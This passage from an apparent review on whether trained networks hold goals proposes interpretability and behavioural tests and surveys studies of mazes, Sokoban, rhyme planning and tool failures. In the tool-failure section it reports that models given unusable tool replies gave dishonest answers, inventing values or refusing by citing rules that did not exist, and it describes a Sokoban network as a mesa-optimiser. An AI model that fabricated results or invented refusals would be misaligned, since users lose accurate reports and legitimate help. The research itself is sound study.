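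A successful edit is not conclusive either, because it may have changed a command instead of a target. Researchers can tell which by making the same edit while the network is in different places. If the edit changes the target to a square in the middle of the maze, the network should go east when it is west of that square and west when it is east of it. An edited command would send it the same way from both places. Researchers should also try random edits of the same size, to check that the original edit does more than disrupt the network.

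Anokhin thought that one model both shapes an action and serves as the standard for its result, which leads to a further prediction. If researchers change the represented object from a coin to a key before the network arrives, the network should accept a key and keep searching if it finds a coin. If the edit changes which object the network heads for, but finding a coin still ends the run, the network would have separate representations for steering and evaluation. It might still have a goal, but not an acceptor in Anokhin's sense.

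To test whether the means can vary, researchers can block the usual corridor or swap the effects of two moves, then let the network observe the change. The network should still bring back the coin by another route. A probe for the target should give the same result as before, while a probe for the route should give a new one. Arghal and colleagues developed similar tools for their language model, with probes for its map of the grid and a separate decoder for its plan. If the supposed target changes whenever the route does, it is probably part of the route. For a simulated arm, the uncontrolled manifold method could provide a finer test.

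### Devaluing the coin

A network could pass many of these tests because it predicts the marked object and has learned to search whenever a prediction fails. A devaluation test can show whether the coin's value also affects the network's behavior. For example, the experimenter could tell a language model that coins are now worthless. The message should not mention the maze or tell the model to avoid coins, since the test would then measure only whether it follows instructions.

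For other networks, researchers may have to change the connections. They could retrain the network in an empty room where it receives a penalty for holding a coin, and then return it to the maze. This would resemble making a rat ill after it eats, as long as the retraining includes none of the moves that lead to the coin. As a control, they would teach a second copy to avoid keys. Then they would offer each copy a choice between a corridor that used to lead to a coin and one that used to lead to a key, with both now empty. The effect of devaluation is

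D = P(coin corridor | key devalued) − P(coin corridor | coin devalued)

If one copy chooses the coin corridor in 80 per cent of runs and the other in 30 per cent, D is 0.5. A D near zero would suggest that the choice does not depend on the coin's current value. Both copies had the same kind of retraining, so general damage to the network should not produce a difference between them.

If only some of the actions leading to a goal decline when the goal loses its value, the pattern may reveal how far ahead a system predicts. Suppose researchers retrained the critic in Red'ko and colleagues' design to give the situation "holding food" a low value. The last action before the food would decline at once, because the model predicts that situation directly. Earlier actions would continue for a while, because the model predicts only one step ahead and the critic would still give the intermediate situations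 their old values, assuming the retraining did not change those too. The rats that pulled a chain and then pressed a lever showed a similar pattern, although Balleine and colleagues explained it differently.

Demin's program would fail the test because it has a list of required results but no values that could fall. It would go on collecting the food until a programmer changed G. The program has a required future in Bernstein's sense, but its behaviour would not be goal-directed by Dickinson and Balleine's definition.

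### Four networks in the maze

If the marked square never moved during training, four kinds of network could perform perfectly. A memorised route would be enough, and so would a reactive policy of turning right at walls and finishing after picking up any object. The other two kinds represent the marked square and the object they expect there. A predictor without a comparator finishes on arrival whatever it finds, while a full result-comparing system finishes only when it holds the marked object. The table shows how each should behave when the map marks a coin:

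| Network | Target moved on the map | Key substituted for the coin | Coin delivered halfway | Internal target edited to an empty square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised route | Goes to the old square | Finishes as usual | Completes the route | Has no target to edit |
| Reactive policy | Follows the walls as before | Finishes as usual | Finishes at once | Has no target to edit |
| Predictor without a comparator | Goes to the new square | Finishes as usual | Continues to the marked square | Goes to the empty square and finishes |
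| Full result-comparing system | Goes to the new square | Searches for a coin | Finishes at once | Goes to the empty square, then searches |

Moving the target, a common test for a goal, does not distinguish the predictor from the full system here. Early delivery distinguishes the reactive policy from the full system only if researchers also try delivering a key. Substituting the object separates the full system from the other three. Editing the network's representation of the target does too, and it adds causal evidence, because the network first follows the edited representation and then reacts when the result does not match it.

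The table's entries describe pure cases, but training could easily produce a mixture. A network might remember a route for familiar mazes and compare results only in new ones. A network might also contain a mismatch signal, like unit B, that has no effect on its behavior. It would then behave like the predictor in the table, and only recordings of its activations would reveal the signal. "Has no target to edit" is also hard to establish, since a probe may miss a target that the network represents in a complicated way. A network that detects the mismatch but navigates too poorly to search for another coin could also look as if it had no comparator.

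### Where is the comparator?

In a designed system, the comparator can be a separate component. For example, *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) describes an architecture that sends a signal to a simulator, a comparator and an activation device. In a trained network, the same function could be in several places, and each needs a different test.

The comparator may operate within a single forward pass, the calculation that turns one input into one output. Suppose a language model reads an instruction to fetch a coin, followed by a report that it has picked up a key. Some layers could represent the required object and the actual one, and later layers could represent whether they match. The model does not need to carry anything over from an earlier step, because the instruction is still in the text. Researchers can look for units like B in successive layers and swap the representation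 of one object while leaving the other alone. If the comparator is there, swapping either one should affect the decision to finish.

A recurrent network passes some of its activations on to the next step, so it can keep a target in memory after the map has disappeared. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports preliminary tests suggesting that one such network's memory held the squares it would leave over the next 16 steps. Such a plan is a sequence of positions, and researchers would still have to find the result it is meant to produce. They could stop the maze network just before it sees the object and replace its memory with the memory from a run in which the map had marked a key. If the original map had marked a coin, the network should now respond to a coin by searching.

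If a model writes out its reasoning, the comparison between expected and actual results may appear in the text. The model might write that it expects a coin in the north-east corner, read that the corner contains a key, and then write that it should look elsewhere. But the written expectation may not be what guides the model. To test this, researchers can change "coin" to "key" in the earlier text and see whether the model accepts the key. If it still searches for a coin, it may be relying on the original instruction or on activations that the edit did not reach. Researchers can also prevent the model from writing anything down. If it still reacts to the mismatch, the comparison does not depend on the text.

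The comparator may also be outside the network. Many systems consist of a language model and an ordinary program that calls it repeatedly. When such a system writes software, the outer program may run a set of tests, send any errors back to the model, and stop when every test passes. The tests represent the required result, and the outer program does the comparing. To find out how much the model contributes, researchers could have the outer program report success when the software is visibly broken. If the model stops, the comparison was probably outside it, but if it disputes the report and keeps working, it must have some standard of its own.

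Anokhin's theory allows for systems of this kind, because he grouped parts by the result they produce together. In the blog post *The unfinished conversation*, yabluchanskiy (2026) argues that a person and a machine can form one functional system, and asks where its acceptor would then be. Kolonin and Krykov divide an agent's memory into layers and compare them to the parts of a system built around a language model: a database of past interactions, the model, the text it is working on, and the current request. On either view, a whole system could meet the criteria even if the model inside it does not. Researchers who find a goal should therefore say whether it belongs to the model or to the larger system.

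The training procedure also contains a comparator, which is easily mistaken for one in the network. In the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the connections. Kolonin and Krykov note that this amounts to their own learning rule with the needs removed and only "expectation minus reality" left. The procedure stops making these comparisons when training ends, so a finished network has a comparator only if it has learned to make comparisons itself.

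## What have researchers found inside trained networks?

Researchers have found representations of future moves and future words inside trained networks, and have changed what a network does next by editing some of these representations. They have much less evidence for the other half of Anokhin's loop, in which a system compares the actual result with the expected one and adjusts its behavior.

### An early classifier

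*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* treats goal-directedness as a single property that a classifier might read from a network's activations. Suppose someone invents a reward at random and works out a good policy for it. If only a few situations earn reward, the policy has to look far ahead to reach them. If nearly every situation earns some, looking ahead matters less. The definition compares how likely each kind of reward is to produce a given policy π:

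G(π) = P(π | few rewarded situations) / P(π | many rewarded situations)

A high G means that π is more typical of the far-sighted kind.

To try a similar idea on language models, the researchers further trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. The training procedure scored only one randomly chosen piece of each text for some copies and every piece for others. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds of copy apart from their activations. When the researchers tried it on copies trained on different problems, it ranked them in the expected order, with one scored piece highest, ten in the middle and full scoring lowest.

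The training method therefore has a detectable effect on the activations. But nobody had independently established that the copies with one scored piece were more goal-directed. All the copies learned to predict text, and scoring the predictions less often does not obviously make a model aim at anything further away. Rajcic and Søgaard add that classifiers of this kind, like behavioural measures, cannot distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it. Later studies have mostly looked for specific information, such as the position of a target, which researchers can check against the facts.

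### GPT-OSS-20B in the maze

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour and activations in the same maze task. The mazes came in five sizes and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze with no circular paths. They generated ten grids for each combination and had the model attempt each grid ten times, for a total of 300 grids and 3,000 runs. A run ended when the model reached the target or had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route required.

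The model chose one of the best available moves 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Walls affected its accuracy more, reducing it from 100 per cent on open floors to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating, reflecting or otherwise rearranging the grids had small estimated effects on success and accuracy, none of them statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.179).

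The useless key often drew the model off course and may also have made it fail more often. When two routes were equally short, the model succeeded slightly less often if one of them had a key on it (71.4 per cent) than if neither did (75.5 per cent). A probe trained to find only the official target would miss whatever in the network represents the key.

The researchers then trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and from the end of its reasoning, just before it gave its move. Each probe took the activations and the coordinates of one square and predicted what was there. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, while a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, classified 39.1 per cent correctly. The better probe correctly labelled the target square 83 to 99 per cent of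 the time and the model's own square 72 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on grid size, but it also gave these labels to neighbouring squares. When the researchers limited it to a single square, that square was on average less than two steps from the correct one, even on the largest grids.

These figures are evidence that the network encodes a rough map including the target's location. They are weaker evidence that it models a result in advance, because the prompt already shows where the target is.

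Arghal and colleagues also found that, on average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves fitted the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were right according to the map, so an inaccurate map may explain some of the model's mistakes. But on an open floor two of the four moves are often equally good, so many mistakes would fit even a bad map. Of the moves that were wrong according to the map, 86.6 per cent were right in the real maze on the smallest grids and 61.1 per cent on the largest. The model must therefore be using information about the maze that the probe does not recover.

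For multi-step plans, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves at once. It could not use its guess about one move to work out the next, so any coherent sequence had to come from the activations. The best decoder got the first move right in 41.5 per cent of cases before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after. From the fifth move onwards, however, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions. All of the first five moves were right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy on the map also fell after reasoning, from about 75 to 60 per cent. Reasoning seems to shift the network from a rough picture of the whole route to its next move.

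As a control, the researchers varied the size of the decoder. If the decoder had been solving the maze by itself, a larger one should have done better, but the four-layer decoder did no better overall than the two-layer one. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though, because routes often continue in a straight line, and a decoder that used only this pattern would beat it. The decoder also recovers only a list of moves, not a model of what they will achieve.

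The decisive test is whether changing the representation changes the move, and the results were mostly negative. The researchers made pairs of small mazes that differed in the position of the target or the model, chosen so that no best move in one was a best move in the other. They then copied activations from the model's run on one maze into its run on the other. Copying them at a single layer (one stage of the network's calculation) changed the model's move in none of 456 attempts. Copying all the layers together did change it, but only at the text of the maze or immediately before the answer. In 144 control attempts, where the same move was best in both mazes, the move never changed.

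Copying every layer's activations at the maze text amounts to giving the model a different maze, and copying them just before the answer may only supply a different answer, so neither edit isolates a target. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers and leave the causal question open.

The experiment could not test for a comparator, because the model saw the complete maze before every move and the maze was always as it appeared. The researchers had tried revealing mazes gradually, but GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model at the time, both retraced their steps and walked towards dead ends they had already seen.

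### Plans in a box-pushing network

Causal evidence is stronger for DRC, a smaller recurrent network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. DRC runs its three layers three times before each move. It learned from reward alone, and its designers gave it no model of how the puzzle works.

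*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes probes for two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. The second is an effect on the puzzle and not just a movement of the player, so it is closer to a result. Probes given only the picture of the board did far worse than probes given the network's activations, so the network had computed something that a simple probe could not read off the board.

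Before the player pushes any boxes, the decoded directions together form paths that mostly run from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the decoded plan came to match the player's later behaviour more closely, as one would expect if the network had used the time to improve the plan.

They then edited the plan in specially built puzzles that offered a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. The edit marked the squares of the short route as ones that the player (or the box) would never use, and pointed the first step towards the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the network went on to solve the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, the researchers made edits of similar size with untrained probes:

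| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes varied a lot, but the gap is wide in most rows. The edit supplied only the start of the long route. The network computed the rest and still got the boxes onto their targets, so it reached the same result by different means.

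Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found where a network of this type stores its plan. Its activations form stacked grids, called channels, with one value for each square of the board. In some channels, a high value on a square means that a box there will later move right. Others represent the other directions or the player's path, and together these are called path channels. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

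Editing the channels for boxes produced the intended alternative move in 86.3 per cent of cases, and editing the channels for the player did so in 53.2 per cent. Edits based on probes succeeded in 82.5 per cent of cases for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to probes also picking up channels that correlate with the plan without controlling it.

They could also work out how the network plans from its connections. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they join. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along the path and erase it, leaving room for another. This looks a little like Anokhin's mismatch, but the network checks a possible path against the board before it moves, when there is no result yet.

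The network's behaviour also differs slightly from what its reward favours. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, which should favour short routes, but the path channels do not record length. The network takes whichever path connects first, which is usually the shorter one, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two. They call it a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues goals through an internal search. The evidence for a search is strong, but the main edits in both studies change routes rather than targets, so they do not show that moving an internal target would send a box somewhere else.

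These results also do not show that the network has a comparator. In some test levels, walls appeared or vanished during play, and the network revised its plan. But it sees the whole board at every step, so it can make a new plan without comparing the board with an earlier expectation.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one piece of text at a time, makes the second line of a couplet rhyme with the first. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

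When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model tended to end on "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected activity for one of two chosen words into 25 other poems. In 70 per cent of cases, the model ended the line on the injected word and changed the rest of the line to lead there. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they studied, either because the model does not always plan or because their tools missed some plans.

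This result meets the requirement that the maze experiment did not. "Rabbit" was not in the prompt, so the model had to produce it in advance, and changing it changed both the end of the line and the words leading up to it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in the openly available Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 model families. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of the second line from activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes placed one step later. As a control, they tried to predict ordinary text eight pieces ahead, roughly the distance to the rhyme, and did no better than guessing from how common each piece is.

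The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this produced the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 48 to 78 per cent, because they used only five pairs of couplets. In every other model the effect was close to zero. Those models continued to rely on the last word of the first line, and replacing its activations did change the rhyme.

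Ma and Rui's probes alone would have suggested that several models had a plan at the line break, but only Gemma used it. The edit in Gemma changed the family of rhymes, not a particular word. The network may hold a requirement, such as "end with the sound of *night*", and choose the word later. *What's the plan?* (2026) also compares planning across language models and reports circuits that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

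### Does a network register a mismatch?

None of the rhyme experiments made the line end on the wrong word to see what the model would do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test. The researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but put a random word, such as "bread", into the model's answer. They then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Normally the model said it was an accident.

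In another condition, the researchers added activity for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then became much more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for using it. Neither adding an unrelated word nor adding "bread" after the answer had the same effect. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the edit had not just overwritten the text.

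The result suggests that the model compares what it said with something it represented beforehand. This experiment comes closest to combining a substitution test with an edit of the expectation. But the added activity may have made bread seem a natural thing to think of when reading that sentence, rather than creating an intention to say it. The model also gave its verdict only because someone asked, and the experiment did not require it to go back and say the word it had meant.

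Other researchers have looked for errors in predicted reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, divided a model's written reasoning into paragraphs. After each one, they let the model finish the problem several times to estimate V, its chance of getting the right answer. The error after paragraph t is

δ = γV(t) − V(t − 1)

where γ is a discount that can be set to 1. If a slip in the algebra lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3, δ is −0.5. A small set of units predicted δ, with activity that rose at unexpected progress and fell at mistakes.

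Xu and colleagues call these "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. They also found "value neurons" that predict V. In a model that solved 75.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, switching off the top 1 per cent of these units in one layer lowered the score to between 1.2 and 37 per cent, depending on the layer. Switching off random units barely changed the score. They also tested factual recall with the top units in one layer switched off, and it barely changed. They describe these experiments as preliminary, partly because the chosen units overlap with ones whose activity is unusually large.

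The dopamine neurons might compare two estimates of success, but they could just as well respond to signs of a mistake in the current paragraph, without using an earlier estimate. To tell these apart, an experiment would have to hold the paragraph constant and change the expectation. Even if the neurons do compare estimates, the resulting error concerns only value. If Anokhin's dog had valued meat and bread equally, finding meat when it expected bread would have given δ = 0.

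*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) goes further by testing for causal effects. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B tasks it had to learn from rewards within a single prompt. They found activity resembling reward prediction errors and the values of actions, and manipulating this activity changed the model's choices in predictable ways. So an error signal can affect what a language model does, at least while it is learning which choices are rewarded.

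Tool use provides a more natural test. Many language models now work as agents that search files, query databases or make bookings, and their tools sometimes return the wrong thing. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials with several models. For each trial, the researchers separately recorded whether the model noticed that something was wrong (detection), whether it then tried anything other than the failed action (change of course), and whether the task ended as it did when the same model worked without faults (recovery).

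Models responded to explicit error messages but mostly missed faults in which the reply had the right form but the wrong content, such as an out-of-date value. Models trained to reason at length detected fewer faults and took more actions than their ordinary counterparts, but recovered no better overall.

A model's response to an explicit error message is poor evidence of a comparator, because the model can learn to try again whenever it reads "error", whatever it was expecting. A unit that responds to every key is poor evidence for the same reason. Giving the model a result with the right form but the wrong content is much closer to giving meat in place of bread. If the model misses the wrong content, that does not prove it had no expectation, because an old price, for example, can look just as plausible as a current one.

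In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) used faults that were often easier to see. In each of their 1,024 tasks, the tool returned something unusable. None of the models' answers was dishonest when the reply carried an error label, but up to 45.3 per cent were dishonest when the label indicated success and the value was, for example, empty, cut off or corrupted. In the dishonest answers, the models either stated a value that the reply could not support or refused while citing a rule that did not exist. A model that invents a missing value may well have detected that it was missing, so these answers are better evidence of what models do after a mismatch than of whether they detect one.

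Part of the difficulty may lie in the text of the tools' replies. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) reports that measures of a reply's likelihood detect replies that break the tool's usual format, but not well-formed replies with inconsistent content. An agent that relied on this kind of surprise to detect faulty replies would therefore miss the well-formed ones.

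*Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a comparator outside the model, a separate program that learns what should be true of a tool's results from successful runs or from the tool's published description. When a result violates one of these conditions, the program warns the agent and lists tools that might fix the problem, but the agent still decides what to do. Agents completed more tasks with these warnings, though in the sample tested the benefit came from the list of tools rather than the explanation of the error. These agents seem to have had at least as much trouble knowing what to try next as knowing that something was wrong.

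Agents can also fail to use helpful information they did not expect. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left complete solutions where agents could come across them. On command-line tasks, agents saw the solution file in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. In 97.54 per cent of runs on everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars, GPT-OSS-120B read that a command would return the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.53 per cent of runs.

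Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for the information they expect and seldom change strategy because of anything else. On the command-line tasks, GPT-OSS-120B used 17.65 per cent of the solutions it had found when its reasoning was set to low, and 45.69 per cent when it was set to high. This increase is hard to explain if models ignore ready-made answers because they regard using them as cheating. Training also made a difference on the everyday tasks, where a model trained only on tasks of that kind used the solution less often than one trained on a broader range.

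### Scoring the studies

The table rates the evidence against the seven criteria. "Shown" means that an experiment supports the point and rules out the obvious alternative explanations, and "suggested" means that a plausible alternative remains. The table omits the LLaMA-2 classifier experiment because it tested none of the criteria.

| Network and task | Result represented before action | Distinct from present situation | Result compared with it | Match stops, mismatch changes activity | Editing it redirects behaviour | Means vary, result stays | Devaluation weakens action |
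|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, mazes | Suggested | Suggested | Untested | Untested | Suggested | Suggested | Untested |
| DRC, Sokoban | Shown | Shown | Untested | Untested | Shown for routes | Shown | Untested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | Shown | Shown | Untested | Untested | Shown | Suggested | Untested |
| Gemma-3-27B, rhymes | Suggested | Suggested | Untested | Untested | Shown | Untested | Untested |
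| Claude Opus 4.1, forced words | Suggested | Untested | Suggested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Qwen models, reward errors | Untested | Untested | Suggested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Llama 3 70B, reward errors | Untested | Untested | Suggested | Suggested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Agents with faulty tools | Untested | Untested | Suggested | Suggested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

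Some of these entries are debatable. Gemma's score for an advance model would be higher if its activations at the line break specified a word and not just a sound. The maze model is rated "suggested" for editing because copying every layer changed its moves, although that edit replaced far more than a target. Its score for varied means is based on its behaviour. It reached the target in rotated mazes and fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way.

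The last column is empty because nobody in these studies made an action's result less valuable and then checked whether the action changed. Switching off value neurons does not count as a devaluation test because it damaged the model's ability to solve problems, which such a test has to leave intact.

No one has tested how the networks with the best evidence for an advance model respond when an action has an unexpected result. Sokoban would suit a first test because researchers can already read and edit the network's plan. The game would need to be modified, since a network that sees the whole board never needs to remember what it expected. Researchers could train a network on a version in which the target squares disappear from view after the first move, and then make a box stop one square short of where the network pushed it. A network that compares the result with what it expected would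 go back to that box, while one that only carries out its plan would move on to the next.

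## Where do the three approaches disagree, and must a goal be represented at all?

No trained network has yet passed all seven tests. An observer who relies on behaviour alone, or on the intentional stance, can find goals in the same networks much more easily. The table applies the three approaches to six systems:

| System | Advance model | Behaviour | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, unless any stored setting counts as a model | Yes or no, depending on the definition | Yes, in a minimal sense |
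| Chess program that searches ahead | Partly: it models results but does not check its predictions | Yes | Yes |
| Language model completing a text | No known comparator | Unclear, because the outcome it serves changes with the text | Yes for the imagined writer, doubtful for the model |
| Language-model agent that checks its results | Yes, if it compares them with an earlier expectation | Yes, if it adapts when its actions have new effects | Yes |
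| Competent system with a memorised policy | No | Yes in familiar conditions, no once they change | Yes, until the predictions fail |
| System with a goal but too little ability | Yes | Often no, unless the measure corrects for ability | Only if its attempts form a pattern |

### The thermostat

The three approaches classify a simple thermostat differently. A strip of metal bends as the room cools, and at a set temperature it closes a switch that turns on the heating. This is purposeful under the 1943 definition, but Kenton and colleagues deny that the thermostat alone is an agent, because it would not adapt if it were rewired. The thermostat has a required value and a comparator, like Bernstein's ring, but it never builds the model of what a particular action will achieve that the advance-model approach requires.

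An observer who takes the intentional stance can explain why a thermostat's switch closed by saying that the thermostat perceived the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be at 65. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* objects to this using a "unity condition". A hungry animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. The desire for food unites them, so mentioning it adds something. In a thermostat, one mechanism already covers every case, so the supposed desire unites nothing further.

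This condition suggests that a heating system would be a better candidate than the thermostat if it could run the boiler, close a window or call an engineer, and switched to another of these whenever one failed. The description "it wants the house warm" would then cover several mechanisms at once.

### The other five systems

A simple chess program lists its possible moves and the likely replies, then evaluates the resulting positions. It therefore models results before it acts, and its rules define checkmate, the result it has to reach. But if the opponent makes an unexpected reply, the program starts a new search from the new position without registering that its prediction was wrong, so it lacks part of Anokhin's loop. The other two approaches can still count the program as goal-directed, because it would play differently if the rules were changed so that a player won by losing all their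 pieces, and because "it wants to win" predicts its moves well.

Suppose a language model receives the opening of a letter from a customer who wants a refund. The best prediction is that the rest of the letter will press for the refund. If the opening comes from the shop's reply, the rest may well refuse one. The desire we use to predict the text belongs to the imagined writer, and it changes with the prompt. Some models choose a rhyme in advance, but no experiment has shown them comparing the planned rhyme with what they wrote.

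The language-model agent is the clearest positive case. Suppose it writes a program that should output 42, runs it, reads 41 and looks for the mistake. This counts as pursuing a goal under all three approaches. If ordinary software compares the two numbers, then under the advance-model approach the goal belongs to the whole system.

The approaches disagree most sharply about memorised policies. A program that stores one route scores perfectly until someone moves the target. But for an 11-by-11 maze with every square open, a table with 14,520 entries (121 squares times 120 targets) could hold the best move from every square to every target. A program using this table would pass the moved-target test without modelling any result. Dennett's "whatever its innards" implies that this program has a goal, but under the advance-model approach it has none.

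In practice, the table could not store an answer for every maze. If each of the 119 squares other than the start and the target can be open or walled, there are more than 10³⁵ possible mazes. A program that handles new mazes must therefore compute at least part of each answer.

The last system might be a maze network that represents the target and recognises a wrong object but navigates so badly that it seldom arrives. It scores low on most behavioural measures but may get full marks on Everitt and colleagues' measure, which corrects for ability. An observer who takes the intentional stance can attribute false beliefs to it, such as that a blocked corridor is open, but this helps only if its errors are regular enough to predict.

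### Facts and words

If two researchers knew everything a system would do in any situation and everything that happens inside it, but still disagreed about whether it has a goal, they would be disagreeing about what "goal" means. The disputes about the thermostat and the table of 14,520 moves are verbal in this sense. But it is a factual question whether a program with a stored route would follow a moved target, or whether a language model contains a comparator, and an observer who saw only successful runs could be wrong about either.

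The choice of word still affects whether a system can be said to have a goal that it has had no opportunity to act on. Dennett describes two views of belief that apply equally well to goals. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, which is an objective internal fact. On the other, it is like having style or talent. The advance-model approach treats goals like viruses, which can be present without symptoms, so it allows for a goal that has never been acted on. Such a goal would matter to a developer whose system has behaved well in every test so far. Observers of behaviour can find it only by giving the system an opportunity to act on it.

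Rajcic and Søgaard think that examining a system's internals can't fully identify its goal, because the surroundings partly determine what the goal is. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A perfect reading of its brain would find "yellow". This is a problem for anyone who expects to find "cheese" inside the mouse. It is less of a problem for a substitution test, because replacing the cheese with a yellow block of wax would show which properties of cheese the mouse expects.

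### Catching a ball without predicting where it will land

According to *Cognitive Representation of Human Action*, Bernstein held that no voluntary action can begin without a model of what should result from it. The American psychologist James Gibson rejected this kind of explanation. He proposed that animals use information in the light reaching their eyes, which already indicates what will happen if they carry on as they are. Nam-Gyoon Kim and Michael Turvey reread Bernstein's "modelling of the future" in this way, replacing the model in the brain with the patterns of optical flow that reach a moving eye.

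The standard example is a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* describes a rule called the Chapman strategy, which uses the ratio of the ball's height above the fielder's eyes to its horizontal distance from the fielder. If this ratio rises at a steady rate, the ball is coming straight to the fielder. If the rise speeds up, the ball will go over the fielder's head, and if the rise slows down, the ball will land in front.

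Suppose a ball leaves the bat at eye level, moving upwards at 20 metres per second and forwards at 10. Ignoring air resistance and rounding gravity to 10, it comes down after four seconds, 40 metres away. For three fielders who stand still, h is:

| Time | Height | Fielder at 40 m | Fielder at 50 m | Fielder at 35 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 2 s | 20 m | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
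| 3 s | 15 m | 1.50 | 0.75 | 3.00 |

For the fielder at 40 metres, h rises by 0.5 every second. The fielder at 50 metres sees the rise slow down and should run forwards, and the one at 35 metres sees it speed up and should run back. A fielder who runs so that the rise stays steady will meet the ball without working out where it will land. Similar rules, such as keeping the ball at a constant bearing, apply to balls hit to one side.

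A driver can brake on the same principle. The eye can pick up τ, the distance to an obstacle divided by the car's speed, from how fast the obstacle's image is growing. A driver who brakes so that τ falls by half a second every second will stop exactly at the obstacle. If the car is 20 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second, τ is 2 seconds. One second later the car is 11.25 metres away, moving at 7.5 metres per second, and τ is 1.5 seconds.

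Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, defends this approach against the best-known argument for internal models. Corrections based on delayed signals can make a movement unstable, so many researchers concluded that the brain must predict the missing information. In a simulated reach of 40 centimetres lasting about a second, control based on the distance between hand and target became unstable with a delay of only 30 milliseconds. Control based on a time like τ stayed stable even with delays of 100 milliseconds or more, and with a delay of 50 milliseconds the hand arrived 100 milliseconds late.

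This weakens the argument that delays require a predictive model, but it doesn't show that a person can reach without storing anything. Bingham's equations include the distance to the target, which the person detects before the hand moves, and a chosen constant that sets the speed of the reach.

### What do fielders actually do?

*Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* reports that fielders watch the ball throughout its flight. This suggests continuous visual control, although a fielder who was predicting the landing place might watch it too. The paths fielders take are even less decisive. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a simulated fielder that estimated the ball's position and chose the best action under uncertainty. It satisfied all the proposed optical rules at once without measuring or representing any of the angles in those rules.

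*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) varied gravity in virtual reality to distinguish between the theories. Eleven people ran after balls launched from 40 metres away, under normal gravity or gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker. The optical rules do not use gravity. The rival model combines what the eye sees with gravity and the ball's size, and continually updates a prediction of when and where the ball will land.

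When gravity was stronger, people running forwards took more curved paths, whereas the optical rule predicted less curved ones. Adding adjustable parameters to the rule did not help. The predictive model reproduced the paths best when it was set so that runners based 19 per cent of their estimate on Earth's gravity and the rest on the simulated gravity. The participants also overestimated the remaining flight time when gravity was strong, as expected of people used to Earth's gravity.

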